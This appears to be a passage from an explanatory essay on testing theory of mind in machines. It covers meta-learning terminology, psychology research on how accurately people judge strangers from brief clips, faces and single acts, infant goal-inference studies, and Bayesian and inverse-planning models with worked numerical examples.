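# Testing Theory of Mind in Machines: Learning About New People from Few Observations

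## What do theory of mind, few-shot learning and meta-learning mean?

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others want, believe, intend and feel, and to use this to predict what they will do. People apply it to fictional characters as well as to people they know. For example, after a few scenes of a *Fantastic Beasts* film, a first-time viewer can often tell which of several unattributed lines belongs to Grindelwald, a villain who talks like a revolutionary. In *Few-Shot Character Understanding in Movies*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a test of this skill for machines. They attribute the skill partly to films the viewer has already seen. Many viewers know Magneto from the *X-Men* series, who also leads a revolt for his own kind and is ruthless towards everybody else, and they use what they know about him to understand Grindelwald.

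So the viewer has two kinds of evidence: a few scenes with Grindelwald, and a lifetime of other people, real and fictional. "Experience" and "data" can each mean either kind, which causes confusion when researchers want to test a machine for the same ability. Psychology has the older vocabulary, which describes what an observer infers about a person, while machine learning has terms for how experience of many cases can speed up learning about the next one.

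### Mental states and traits

The term "theory of mind" comes from research on chimpanzees. Premack and Woodruff (1978) proposed that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because attributing them allows predictions about behaviour. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched short videotapes of a man struggling to reach bananas and then chose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials.

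That result fits with Sarah understanding what the man wanted, but it also has simpler explanations. She might have been completing a familiar sequence, or picking what she would do in his place. To test the second possibility, Premack and Woodruff changed the man. For Keith, a trainer she liked, Sarah picked the photograph of a good outcome in all eight trials. For Bill, whom she did not seem to like, she picked a good outcome in two of eight trials and a mishap in the other six. Her choices therefore depended on who the man was, but they probably expressed what she wanted to happen to him rather than a prediction of what he would do. A follow-up tested whether she would expect less of a four-year-old than of an adult. It was inconclusive, because she chose the correct solution in five of six trials for each, and the tasks turned out to be ones that children of four and a half can manage.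 The earliest work on theory of mind thus left open whether an observer expects different things of different individuals.

Primatologists answered the 1978 question with a no and put it aside for a time, while researchers on child development took it up, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The developmental researchers' main tool became the false-belief test, which checks whether someone can predict the behaviour of a person who believes something untrue. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner ran the first in 1983. Children watched a character put an object in one place and leave, saw the object moved while he was away, and then had to point to where he would look when he came back. To pass, they had to answer from what the character knew rather than what they knew themselves. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both of the stories they saw,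 compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds, according to the abstract reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*.

In the best-known version, Sally puts her ball in a basket and goes out, and Anne moves it to a box. The right answer is that Sally will look in the basket. *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* (Conway, Catmur and Bird, 2019) considers a very suspicious Sally who half expects Anne to steal from her. This Sally may well go to Anne's box first. She has seen the same events as in the original story, but the right answer changes because her character is different. The standard story avoids this problem by giving Sally no particular character.

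A mental state is a belief, desire, intention or emotion a person has at a given time, such as Sally's belief that the ball is in the basket. A trait is a lasting feature of a person that shapes behaviour across situations, such as honesty, a fixed preference or Sally's suspiciousness. Traits make some mental states more likely than others, but how much they matter depends on the situation. Conway and colleagues give the example of someone being chased by a bear, whose state of mind is fairly obvious whatever their traits. Traits matter more for working out what two people are thinking or feeling as they leave similar job interviews.

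Long, Cuve and colleagues (2022), in *Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds*, filmed mock interviews. The interviewers and candidates privately reported what they were thinking and completed a personality questionnaire. Fifty-five adults then watched the films and estimated the traits and thoughts of the people in them. Errors about a person's traits were associated with errors about that person's thoughts, and when viewers revised their view of someone's traits, their guesses about that person's thoughts changed too. This is fairly good evidence that people use traits when they infer mental states, at least among the students and other young adults who took part. The task has an advantage over most such tests because the people on screen had real thoughts against which the viewers' guesses could be checked.

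### Learning from few examples, and learning how to

"Few-shot" means based on a small number of observations of a person or task. A shot is one example. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe systems that adapt to a task within K shots, and use "one-shot" only when the system gets a single example and "zero-shot" only when it gets none.

Their example is classifying animal pictures. A standard program can learn to tell cats from dogs from a large set of labelled photographs, but its score on new photographs of cats and dogs doesn't measure whether it could tell cats from horses. If there are many kinds of animal but only ten pictures of each, eight for training and two for checking, an ordinary program has far too little data to learn from scratch. Yet telling cats from horses takes much the same skills as telling cats from dogs, which include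 finding the animal in the picture, recognizing the shape of its ears and nose, and following its outline. A system that learns these skills from many small problems may then need only a handful of pictures for the next one.

This is meta-learning, which means learning from many tasks how to learn a new task from little data. The survey *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) notes that even specialists use the term inconsistently, and that a broad definition would include ordinary methods for tuning a program's settings. According to the survey, modern meta-learning differs because its training explicitly aims to improve how well the system learns.

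The formal scheme has two levels. At the upper level, the experimenter divides the tasks into a meta-training set and a meta-test set, often with a third set for choosing settings along the way. At the lower level, each task has its own small training set and its own test set. Meta-training then goes round a loop:

1. Draw a task from the meta-training set.
2. Adapt to it, using only its small training set.
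3. Measure the errors on that task's test set.
4. Use those errors to adjust what all tasks share, so that the next adaptation goes better.

Let φ be the shared knowledge, Sᵢ the small training set of task i, and Qᵢ its test set. The adaptation procedure A produces a solution specific to the task, θᵢ = A(φ, Sᵢ). Meta-training looks for the φ that minimizes the average loss of θᵢ on Qᵢ across the meta-training tasks. All of these tasks influence φ, while θᵢ depends on φ and the few examples in Sᵢ. During meta-testing, φ stays fixed. The system adapts to each task in the meta-test set using its few training examples and is scored on the remaining examples.

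The two divisions reveal different kinds of memorising. A system that has only stored Sᵢ will do badly on Qᵢ. If it has learnt to recognise cats and dogs well, but not how to learn a new animal, it will do well on Qᵢ but fail on the meta-test set.

### Each person as a task

The step from animals to people is short. Let each person be a task.

| In the scheme | Animal pictures | People |
|---|---|---|
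| A task | Telling cats from horses | One particular person |
| Its small training set | A few labelled pictures | The first few observations of that person |
| Its test set | Other pictures of cats and horses | What that person does next |
| Shared knowledge | How to read ears, noses and outlines | How people behave, and how they differ |
| Meta-test tasks | Animals new to the system | Strangers |

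An observation here is one piece of evidence about a particular person, such as an action, a choice or a scene.

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, set the problem up this way for artificial agents in small grid worlds. In one experiment, their network was trained on 1,000 agents and was given between zero and ten past episodes of an agent before predicting its next move. They call what the network has learnt about agents in general a "general theory of mind", and what it has learnt about a single agent an "agent-specific theory of mind". The first is a prior (what an observer expects of an agent before observing it) and the second is a posterior (what the observer expects afterwards). Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, makes a similar distinction. In his definition, a process takes an agent and returns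 a model of that agent, and the model takes a scene and returns conclusions about what the agent intends, feels or will do. The process keeps changing as the observer gains experience.

A phrase like "the system has accumulated a lot of data about people" can mean that the system has observed many people, or that it has a long per-person record, meaning many observations of the one person in question. Suppose one system has 10,000 observations of one woman, and another has 20 observations each of 1,000 people. The first should predict the woman's behavior much better, since its data cover her habits and most of the exceptions to them. But when both systems are given five observations of a stranger, the first cannot tell which of the woman's regularities are common to people in general and which are hers alone. If she always answers letters the same day, for example, it cannot tell whether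 other people do too. The second has data on who answers promptly and who doesn't, and perhaps on what else the prompt ones have in common.

Baxter (2011) formalizes this intuition in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*. He argues that a learner facing a single task is likely to pick up assumptions that suit only that task. He then proves that when a learner has to find useful features for a whole family of tasks, the number of examples it needs of each task scales roughly as a + b/n, where n is the number of tasks, a is the number of examples one task would need if the learner already had the right features, and b measures how large a range of features it must search. For illustration, suppose a is 10 and b is 10,000, and ignore constant factors. With one task, the learner needs about 10,010 examples. With 1,000 tasks, it needs about 20 of each, and a new task of the same kind then needs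 close to the minimum of 10. The guarantee holds only for new tasks from the same source as the old ones, so for people it would cover only strangers from the population the observer already knows.

The comparison above is not quite fair, because the second system has 20,000 observations and the first has only 10,000. In *How to Distribute Data across Tasks for Meta-learning?*, Cioba, Bromberg and colleagues (2021) fixed the total number of labelled examples in image recognition and studied whether it is better to have many tasks with few examples each or few tasks with many. The best number of examples per task settled at about seven on one set of images and about ten on another, and stayed there as the total grew, so extra data should go into new tasks. These figures come from one meta-learning method applied to images and should not be carried over to people. But an optimum may also exist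 for learning about people, since an observer who saw each of 10,000 people only once could hardly tell a bad-tempered man from a man having a bad day.

There is some evidence that people's knowledge of others in general helps them judge particular individuals. Long and colleagues also asked their viewers how likely various traits were to occur together in the population, and compared the answers with data from a large sample. Viewers whose answers were more accurate also judged the individuals on screen more accurately. The researchers accept that the causation could run either way. Knowing which traits go together may help people judge individuals, or people who judge individuals well may end up with a better picture of the population.

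Knowing many people doesn't guarantee an accurate picture of what people are like. Conway and colleagues imagine someone who has lived among untrustworthy people and so overestimates how suspicious the average stranger is. Even if that person has known as many people as anyone else, they will start with inaccurate expectations of Sally.

A different objection is that an observer may need little or no experience of other people to make a good first guess about a stranger. Cuzzolin holds that the natural first model of an agent never met before is oneself, so the observer asks what it would do in the agent's place. Conway and colleagues reply that one's own mind is a good model only of minds like it, and a good model of an unknown person only if one happens to be near the average. On this view, imagining oneself in a stranger's place could supply a first guess, but it would not show the observer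 how other people differ from that guess.

Humans may need only a few examples for a new task, but they bring a lot of earlier experience to it. *Is Learning the n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning the First?*, an early paper on the transfer of knowledge between tasks, gives the example of learning to drive. The learner may take few lessons but has years of practice with movement, traffic, language and reasoning. The film viewer who sees a handful of scenes likewise has decades of experience with other people. "Few-shot" refers to the number of examples for one task, and a system may have trained on any number of tasks before it. *On Data Efficiency of Meta-learning* (2021) points out that popular few-shot image benchmarks limit the examples in each task but generate a practically unlimited supply of training tasks from a large pool of pictures. Two systems given the same five observations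 of a stranger may therefore have had very different earlier training.

A high score on a test about people can come from knowing the person in question for a long time, or from having known enough other people to learn something useful about a new person from a short acquaintance. We can't tell which from the score alone, so for any test of theory of mind in machines, we have to ask which kind of experience it rewards.

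## How much can people tell about a stranger?

Psychologists have studied how quickly people judge strangers, how much those judgments agree, and how accurate they are. People can easily mistake evidence about one of these for evidence about another. Suppose ten people see a photograph of a man and all call him honest within a second. Their judgments are quick and they agree, but to test whether they are right, somebody would have to watch what the man does when, for example, a shopkeeper hands him too much change. Accuracy matters most here, because observers who share a prejudice will also agree quickly.

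### Brief clips of behaviour

*Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992) pooled studies in which judges saw or heard each person for no more than five minutes. It included only studies that checked the judgments against an outside standard, such as whether a speaker was lying, whether a patient was depressed, or how supervisors rated a therapist. It excluded studies that checked judgments only against people's descriptions of themselves, partly because people differ in how well they know themselves. The 44 studies gave 38 independent results, with an average correlation of .39 between the judges' ratings and the outcomes (95% confidence interval .34 to .48).

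A correlation of 0 means that ratings and outcomes have no linear relation, and 1 means that they have a perfect positive one. Values in between are easier to interpret as the chance that, of two strangers picked at random, the one with the higher rating also has the higher outcome. If both ratings and outcomes follow a bell curve, this chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation. For r = .39 it is about 63%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The judges therefore did better than chance, but anyone who relied on their ratings to compare two strangers would be wrong about 37% of the time.

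Judges who saw less than half a minute of a person did about as well as those who saw four or five minutes. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because only eight of the 38 results came from more than two minutes of observation, and the short and long clips mostly came from different studies with different questions. It also doesn't show whether judges would do better after weeks or months.

In their best-known experiment, Ambady and Rosenthal (1993, *Half a Minute*) took videotapes of 13 graduate students teaching university classes and cut three ten-second clips from each. Nine undergraduates watched the clips without sound and rated each teacher on 15 qualities, including warmth, confidence and honesty. The average of these ratings correlated .76 with the evaluations that the teachers' own students gave at the end of the semester. Correcting for physical attractiveness only lowered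 the correlation to .74, so the teachers' looks explained very little of it. In a second study, eight judges rated 13 high-school teachers, and their ratings correlated .68 with the principal's. Ambady and Rosenthal then shortened the clips to five and two seconds. Across both groups of teachers and all three lengths, the combined correlation was .59.

Thirteen teachers is a small sample. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly .36 to .92 around the figure of .76, so the true relationship could be modest or very strong. The high-school study has another weakness, because the principal gave every teacher either a four or a five out of five. But the basic result has held up in a larger sample. Babad, Avni-Babad and Rosenthal, in *Prediction of students' evaluations from brief instances of professors' nonverbal behavior*, filmed professors in 67 courses and found that nine-second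 clips predicted the students' ratings, even though the clips conveyed nothing of what the professors were saying.

The judges were predicting student evaluations, which are themselves impressions. A confident manner might please both a judge for thirty seconds and a class for a whole semester, whether or not the students learn more. Ambady and Rosenthal cite research in which student ratings correlate with learning, which lessens this concern, but they did not measure learning themselves.

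And the figure of .76 belongs to a panel. Any one judge has quirks, and when nine judges' ratings are combined the quirks tend to cancel. Psychologists describe this with a reliability coefficient, which estimates how closely the ratings would match those of another judge or panel of the same kind. For the overall impression of the college teachers, it was .85 for the nine judges together and only .36 for one judge. From these numbers we can estimate how well a typical single judge would have predicted the student evaluations:

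.76 × √(.36 / .85) ≈ .49

Given two teachers, the panel would rank the better-rated one higher about 77% of the time, and a single judge about 66%. Anyone comparing a machine with "human accuracy" on such a task has to decide whether to use the accuracy of a panel or of a single judge.

### Faces

People judge character from a photograph of a face as readily as from a clip, even though a photograph shows almost no behaviour. Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov, in *First impressions* (2006), showed people unfamiliar faces for 100 milliseconds and asked about one trait in each of five experiments: attractiveness, likeability, trustworthiness, competence or aggressiveness. These judgments correlated highly with judgments that people made of the same faces with no time limit. More time did not significantly raise the correlations, but it made people more confident.

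Willis and Todorov found that people who see a face for a tenth of a second form impressions that tend to agree with other people's impressions of the same photograph. They did not check whether the people who looked aggressive were aggressive, so the experiment does not show that people can judge character accurately that quickly.

Other researchers have tested accuracy and found it poor. Todorov, Olivola and colleagues (2015) reviewed this work and gave several reasons to distrust the more impressive claims. One is that photographs of the same person differ a lot. In a study they describe, British participants rated the attractiveness of 20 Dutch celebrities they did not know, using 20 pictures of each. The ratings varied about as much between pictures of one celebrity as between celebrities. Another study found the same for extroversion. Even the person who looked least extroverted overall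 had at least one picture that looked more extroverted than some picture of the person who looked most extroverted. Much of this variation was due to smiling. A smile is decent evidence of how somebody feels at that moment, but the viewers treated it as evidence of a trait.

Another reason is that a face reveals a person's sex, ethnicity and approximate age, and these can account for all of the accuracy. Shown two rival American candidates, people picked out the Republican 56% of the time. But Republican candidates were more often male, white and older than their opponents. Among pairs of the same sex and ethnicity who were less than 25 years apart in age, accuracy fell to 50.7%, which is chance. People had some knowledge of which groups tend to belong to which party, and they would have done better to use more of it. Simple rules that used only sex, ethnicity and age, and guessed when these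 did not differ, easily beat the human judges.

People can fail to use a prior even when they are given one. In a further experiment that Todorov and colleagues report, the share of Republicans among the photographs ranged from 10% to 90%, and half the participants were told the share in advance. Someone who knows that 90% of the people are Republicans can score 90% by answering "Republican" every time. Those who were told the share did far worse, because they relied on the faces over what they already knew. An observer with good general knowledge of people may therefore still give it the wrong weight when judging a particular person.

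Accuracy would be most useful for judging trustworthiness, but the evidence is mixed and never encouraging. *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (Foo, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022) combined the existing studies and found a correlation of .14 between how trustworthy a face looked and how trustworthy the person was. By the formula above, the more trustworthy-looking of two strangers would be the more trustworthy about 54% of the time. Foo and colleagues think this is unlikely to be of practical use.

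Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022), in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, found no accuracy when real money was at stake. People first decided how much of a sum of up to 30 Swiss francs they would return to a stranger who had trusted them with it. Then 131 students saw photographs of 31 of these people and chose, for each, whether to hand over ten francs, which would be tripled. The students' choices were unrelated to how much the people in the photographs gave back. In a second study, 266 students were paid for correct predictions and did no better. There is little practical difference between a very small effect and none, and more recent reviews are similarly doubtful. Sutherland and Young (2022) describe the accuracy of trait impressions from faces as limited at best, and Over and Cook say such impressions are rarely accurate.

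### One act

Most of what people know about strangers comes from what they see them do, and a single act is often enough to prompt a judgment. When people infer someone's character without being asked to, psychologists call it spontaneous trait inference. A direct question would prompt the inference, so researchers test for it indirectly. In a typical experiment, participants see a photograph of a man beside a sentence about a reporter who steps on his girlfriend's feet while they dance. Later they see the photograph with the word "clumsy" and say whether that word was in the sentence. It was not, but people wrongly say yes more often than they do for words the sentence did not imply.

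*Spontaneous Trait Inferences From Behavior* (Bott, Brockmann and colleagues, 2022) combined results from 86 publications, with 13,630 participants in total. The average effect was 0.59 (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.66), which is the average difference between implied and control words divided by the standard deviation of that difference across participants. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 72% of participants would show the effect. Bott and colleagues expected a larger effect in Europe and North America than in China and Japan, because they thought people in more collectivist cultures pay more attention to circumstances. The averages were 0.62 and 0.51 respectively, but the difference was not statistically significant.

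When people read a sentence implying that a man is clumsy, they seem to connect the trait with him, rather than merely having the word "clumsy" brought to mind. *The person reference process in spontaneous trait inferences* (Todorov and Uleman, 2004) tested this by showing two faces with each sentence, only one of which belonged to the person described. Participants later misremembered the implied trait word as part of the sentence more often when it appeared with that person's face than with the other. This still happened with 120 faces to keep apart, and when the memory test came a week later.

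So people attribute traits to individuals after one observation and continue to do so for some time. They may be wrong, since the reporter could be a good dancer who was wearing new shoes. The experiments measure whether people infer traits, but they can't show whether the inferences are correct, because the people in the sentences have no real character to check them against. Kruse (2022), in *Spontaneous State Inferences*, also found that people infer passing mental states from single acts at least as much as they infer traits. Somebody who yawns and goes to bed may be lazy, but is more likely to be tired. Participants seemed to keep such possibilities open, sometimes inferring a state and a trait from the same act. That is sensible, because one act is usually not enough to tell a state from a trait. If the person is in bed by eight every night for a month, tiredness on a particular evening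 explains less of the behavior.

### Infants and toddlers

Children form expectations about what particular people want long before they can describe anyone's character. In a classic experiment by Amanda Woodward (1998), infants watched a person repeatedly reach for one of two toys, say a bear rather than a ball, until the infants lost interest. Then the toys swapped places. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (2023) recounts that infants of six and nine months looked longer when the person reached to the same place for the other toy than when she reached to the new place for the same toy. Researchers generally take longer looking as a sign that something was unexpected. On that reading, the infants had encoded the reach as being for the bear rather than toward one side.

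Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out an ambiguity in experiments like this. A person who always takes the bear and leaves the ball might want the bear or might be avoiding the ball. Both explanations predict the same reaches as long as the same two toys are on the table, so watching more of those reaches would not help. To tell the explanations apart, an observer would need to see the person choose between the bear and something else, or the ball and something else.

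This research is relevant to strangers because infants come to treat a goal as belonging to one person. Buresh and Woodward (2007) repeated the procedure with 13-month-olds but brought in a new person for the test. Infants who saw the original person reach for a different toy looked longer, as before, but those who saw the new person do so did not. They seem to have learnt that the first woman wants the bear without concluding that everybody does, which is a simple version of the distinction between knowing about one person and knowing about people in general.

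Toddlers can also learn that someone's tastes differ from their own. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997) had an experimenter taste crackers and raw broccoli in front of 159 children aged 14 or 18 months. For some children she looked delighted with the broccoli and disgusted by the crackers, although nearly all the children preferred crackers. Then she held out her hand and asked for some food. The 14-month-olds tended to give her crackers anyway, as if she shared their taste, while the 18-month-olds tended to give her the food she had seemed to like. This was one study with one pair of foods, so the exact ages matter less than the fact that a child can make this correction after such a short demonstration.

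Liu, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Spelke (2017) asked whether infants can tell how much someone wants a thing from how hard they work for it. They showed ten-month-olds animations of a character who reached two targets equally often but worked harder to reach one of them, for example by jumping a higher wall. Infants then expected the character to prefer that target. They did the same when the obstacle was a wider gap or a steeper slope. The infants could not have inferred this preference by counting visits, because the counts were equal. They needed some idea of effort, and of characters as unwilling to exert it without a reason.

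These experiments show how much an observer can learn from a few actions when it already expects people to have goals and to avoid wasted effort. They don't measure how accurately infants judge real people, because the researchers script the actors and decide in advance which continuation is consistent. The results are also averages over groups of infants whose looking times vary a good deal. Researchers have since turned several of these designs into tests for machines.

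### Getting to know someone

Accuracy rises above the level of the brief clips as people get to know someone, but how much depends on the trait and the kind of contact. Connelly and Ones (2010) carried out three meta-analyses of personality ratings by other people, covering 44,178 individuals in 263 samples. They assessed accuracy by whether raters agreed with each other and with the person's own ratings, and whether their ratings predicted behaviour. Seeing a person more often improved accuracy somewhat, but substantial improvement required a close relationship. Closeness helped most with traits that are hard to see from outside, such as emotional stability, and little with traits that people strongly approve or disapprove of, such as agreeableness.

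This fits everyday experience. Colleagues can tell within a day that a new arrival is talkative, but it may take years, or a long conversation, to learn that he lies awake worrying. It also helps explain why longer clips gave Ambady and Rosenthal's judges no advantage. The fourth minute of a lecture mostly shows the same behavior as the first, whereas a friend of ten years has seen the lecturer in many other situations.

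Comparisons between friends and acquaintances have a weakness, because people may become close to those they find easy to understand. Friends also hear a person describe himself, which would raise their agreement with his own ratings even if they had observed none of his behaviour. Letzring, Wells and Funder (2006) partly avoided these problems by having strangers meet in groups of three, under controlled conditions that varied how much information they could pick up about each other and how useful it was. They compared the strangers' judgments with a portrait of each person drawn from several sources, not just from that person's own account. Accuracy increased with the amount of information, which is better evidence that observation itself makes people more accurate, at least within a laboratory meeting.

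More evidence can help only an observer who is willing to change an opinion, and first impressions from faces are somewhat hard to change. Todorov and colleagues describe investment games in which players could see how a partner had behaved in the past, which was the only useful information they had. Seeing it reduced the influence of the partner's face but did not eliminate it.

Mann and Ferguson (2015) found that the right piece of information can completely reverse an impression based on behaviour. Their participants read about a man who broke into his neighbours' houses and carried off precious things, and they disliked him. They then learnt that the houses had been on fire and that the precious things were children. Their opinion reversed, even on an indirect measure designed to detect reactions that people do not state outright. The indirect measure shifted much less when participants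 instead learnt about a separate, equally admirable act. That act only counted in the man's favour, while the fire changed the meaning of everything participants had already read.

A learning curve, which plots accuracy about new people against the number of observations of each, should therefore differ between traits. Human judges start near chance when they see only a face, and somewhat above chance when they see a little behaviour. Their accuracy can then stay flat through several minutes of the same kind of evidence and jump when they learn a single fact of a different kind.

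## Why can a few observations be enough?

A few observations of a stranger can be enough if the observer already knows what people are like and how they differ. The observer then only has to work out which familiar kind of person the stranger is. The observer infers at two levels, first using experience of a population to form a prior for any stranger from it, then using observations of the particular stranger to update that prior to a posterior.

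### Predicting one person's next act

Suppose that half of all people are prompt and answer a letter the same day 90% of the time, while the other half are slow and do so 20% of the time. An observer who knows only this should give a new person a 55% chance of answering her first letter the same day. If she does, the observer multiplies each type's share of the population by how often that type answers the same day, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for prompt people and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for slow ones. The chance that she is prompt is therefore 0.45 / 0.55, or 82%. The chance that she answers the next letter the same day is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2, or about 77%.

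In general, if t stands for a possible trait:

P(next act | acts seen) = Σₜ P(next act | t) × P(t | acts seen)

P(t | acts seen) ∝ P(acts seen | t) × P(t)

The first line averages the prediction over all the traits the person might have, giving more weight to the likelier ones. The second line is Bayes' rule, where ∝ means that the observer rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The observer learns from other people how common each trait is, P(t), and how traits are linked to behaviour, so the only information needed from the stranger is the acts seen.

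The averaging matters because an observer who decided that the correspondent was prompt would predict 90% and ignore the possibility that she might usually be slow but happened to reply quickly. The formula also assumes that only her traits connect her past acts with her future ones. If she answered quickly because she was off work that week, a mental state or a circumstance links the two letters, and the observer would need to include it.

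### Five possible actions

Real traits come in more than two kinds. Rabinowitz and colleagues began with artificial agents that could move up, down, left or right, or stay where they were. Each agent had a fixed probability of taking each action, and the agents differed only in these five probabilities. The researchers drew them from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate sets of probabilities that add up to 1. The distribution has a single setting, a. When a is small, each agent takes almost the same action every time, though different agents favour different actions. When a is large, every agent takes a mix of actions.

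The Dirichlet distribution makes the averaging easy. If p₁ to p₅ are an agent's five probabilities, the prior is proportional to the product of the terms pₖᵃ⁻¹. Seeing action k a total of nₖ times multiplies this by pₖ to the power nₖ. The posterior is therefore another Dirichlet distribution, with a + nₖ in place of a for each action. Its average gives the prediction. After n sightings of one action in N observations, the probability that the agent takes that action next is

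(a + n) / (5a + N)

The prior works like a set of imaginary earlier observations, with *a* for each of the five actions and 5*a* in total. With *a* = 0.01, the total is only a twentieth of an observation, so a single real observation outweighs it. With *a* = 3, the total is fifteen.

| Identical sightings | Prediction if a = 0.01 | Prediction if a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 96% | 25% |
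| 5 | 99% | 40% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 52% |
| 105 | 99.96% | 90% |

Two observers can therefore be right to draw very different conclusions from the same single act. One sighting is nearly enough to know an agent in the first population, but in the second it takes 105 identical sightings to reach 90%, and few agents would ever produce such a run. Whether a few observations are enough depends on how consistent the agents are.

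### The cost of a wrong prior

Suppose that an observer who has only seen consistent agents (a = 0.01) meets one from the varied population (a = 3), and the agent moves left. The observer gives a 96% chance that the agent will move left again, but the correct figure is 25%.

We can measure the harm with a logarithmic score, −ln p, where p is the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happens next. Lower scores are better. His average score is 3.50, compared with 1.60 for an observer with the right prior. An observer who had seen nothing and gave each action 20% would score 1.61, so with this prior he does much worse than if he had not looked. The opposite mistake, expecting variety from a consistent agent, does less harm. That observer averages 1.40 where 0.21 was possible, which is still better than not looking.

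Testing only which next action the observers think is most likely would reveal none of this, because after one sighting all these observers would answer "left", except the one who saw nothing.

More evidence helps, though not immediately. If the agent's second move is up, the overconfident observer lowers his probability that the next move is left from 96% to 49%, but he now believes the agent almost never does anything except move left or up. An observer who has known both kinds of agent in equal numbers does better. After the first move, she puts the probability of left at 61%, halfway between the two answers. A second move to the left would raise this to 84%. A move up would instead make her 95% sure that the agent is one of the varied ones, and she would lower the probability of left to 25%. She uses the second move to judge how much to rely on the first. Rabinowitz and colleagues found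 that a network trained on a mixture of the two populations learned to adjust in this way.

The same arithmetic describes one common form of stereotyping, with a group in place of the agent and the group's members in place of the agent's actions. Someone who expects the members of any group to be alike will conclude from one rude member that nearly all of them are rude.

Stereotyping also applies beliefs about a group to an individual. Suppose a shopkeeper believes that people from a certain town cheat 80% of the time. If he holds this belief as firmly as if he had seen a new customer cheat in four of five purchases, ten honest purchases will lower his estimate to 4/15, or 27%. If he holds it as firmly as if he had seen the customer cheat in 80 of 100 purchases, the same ten honest purchases will lower it only to 80/110, or 73%. His average may be wrong and, separately, his confidence may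 be too high, which would make a wrong average hard to correct. Correcting it is even harder if he refuses to serve people from the town, because he then never sees them behave honestly.

Every prior about a stranger comes from other people, so using knowledge of a group isn't inherently a mistake. It leads to errors when the group average is wrong or the observer is too confident in it. A landlord who turns away an applicant because of a statistic about his group may be treating him unfairly even if the statistic is accurate.

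Nisbett and Kunda (1985), in *Perception of Social Distributions*, point out that correct inferences about people often require an accurate picture of how attitudes and behaviour are distributed. That includes how much one person's behaviour varies from day to day, and psychologists have long disagreed about whether people judge this accurately. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate* describes the situationist view that behaviour depends mostly on the situation and that people see others as more consistent than they are. In the terms used here, people's a is too small. W. W. Norton's *Wrapping It Up* replies that traits predict behaviour better than situationists allow, and that even their supposed upper limit, a correlation of about .40, is more impressive than it sounds. By the conversion used earlier for brief clips, it means ranking two people correctly about 63% of the time. The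 reply also holds that people can be consistent relative to others even when their behaviour changes with the situation. For example, a talkative man says less at a funeral than at a party, but he may still be the most talkative person at both.

The reply is a convincing defence of traits. Still, 63% is far from the regularity of an agent with a = 0.01, and anyone who thinks a single act settles a stranger's character is probably overconfident.

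### Inverse planning

Counting an agent's actions leaves out the reasons for them. If an agent has gone left ten times to reach its lunch and somebody then moves the lunch to the right, the formula above still gives a high probability that the agent will go left. An observer who knows why the agent went left can predict what it will do when circumstances change.

Inverse planning means inferring goals and beliefs by asking which of them would make the observed actions sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed it as a model of how people understand what others do. It works as follows:

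1. List the desires and beliefs the person might have, with a prior probability for each combination.
2. For each combination, work out what a sensible person would do in this situation.
3. Compare this with what the person did, which gives the probability of the action under each combination.
4. Multiply by the prior and rescale, as in the letters example.
5. To predict what the person will do somewhere else, plan forward from the desires and beliefs that now seem likely.

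In *The naïve utility calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) propose that people, from early in life, expect others to choose the plan with the highest utility, meaning the reward of the outcome minus the cost of getting it. They would expect this of a man who walks past a near café to reach a far one, for example. Since people sometimes choose badly, the probability of a plan is proportional to exp(U/κ), where U is its utility and κ is the amount of noise in the choice.

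Suppose the extra walk counts as −2 units, a preference for either café counts as +4, and κ is 1. Before the man moves, the observer considers three possibilities equally likely.

| What the man likes | Before | Chance that he would walk to the far café | After he walks to the far café | After he stops at the near café |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The near café more | 33% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 50% |
| Both equally | 33% | 12% | 12% | 44% |
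| The far café more | 33% | 88% | 88% | 6% |

The long walk is strong evidence that the man prefers the far café, because he would rarely bother otherwise. If he stops at the near café, he probably doesn't strongly prefer the far one, but we can't tell whether he likes the near one or was just being lazy. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues derive the general rule that a choice that takes a lot of effort reveals more about what somebody wants than an easy one does. A refusal reveals more when the thing refused was easy to get. Somebody might want a biscuit and still not cross the city for it, but if they won't cross the room for it, they don't much want it.

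Children seem to follow this logic. In an experiment that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe, a puppet chose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. Although the puppet chose each snack once, five-year-olds recognised that it preferred crackers. *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) explains infants' expectations with the same reasoning about rewards and costs.

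The café example leaves out beliefs, since the man knows where both cafés are. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) adds them. In its main scenario, a hungry student leaves his office. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spaces. He can see the Korean truck in the near space, but a building hides the far space. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean truck.

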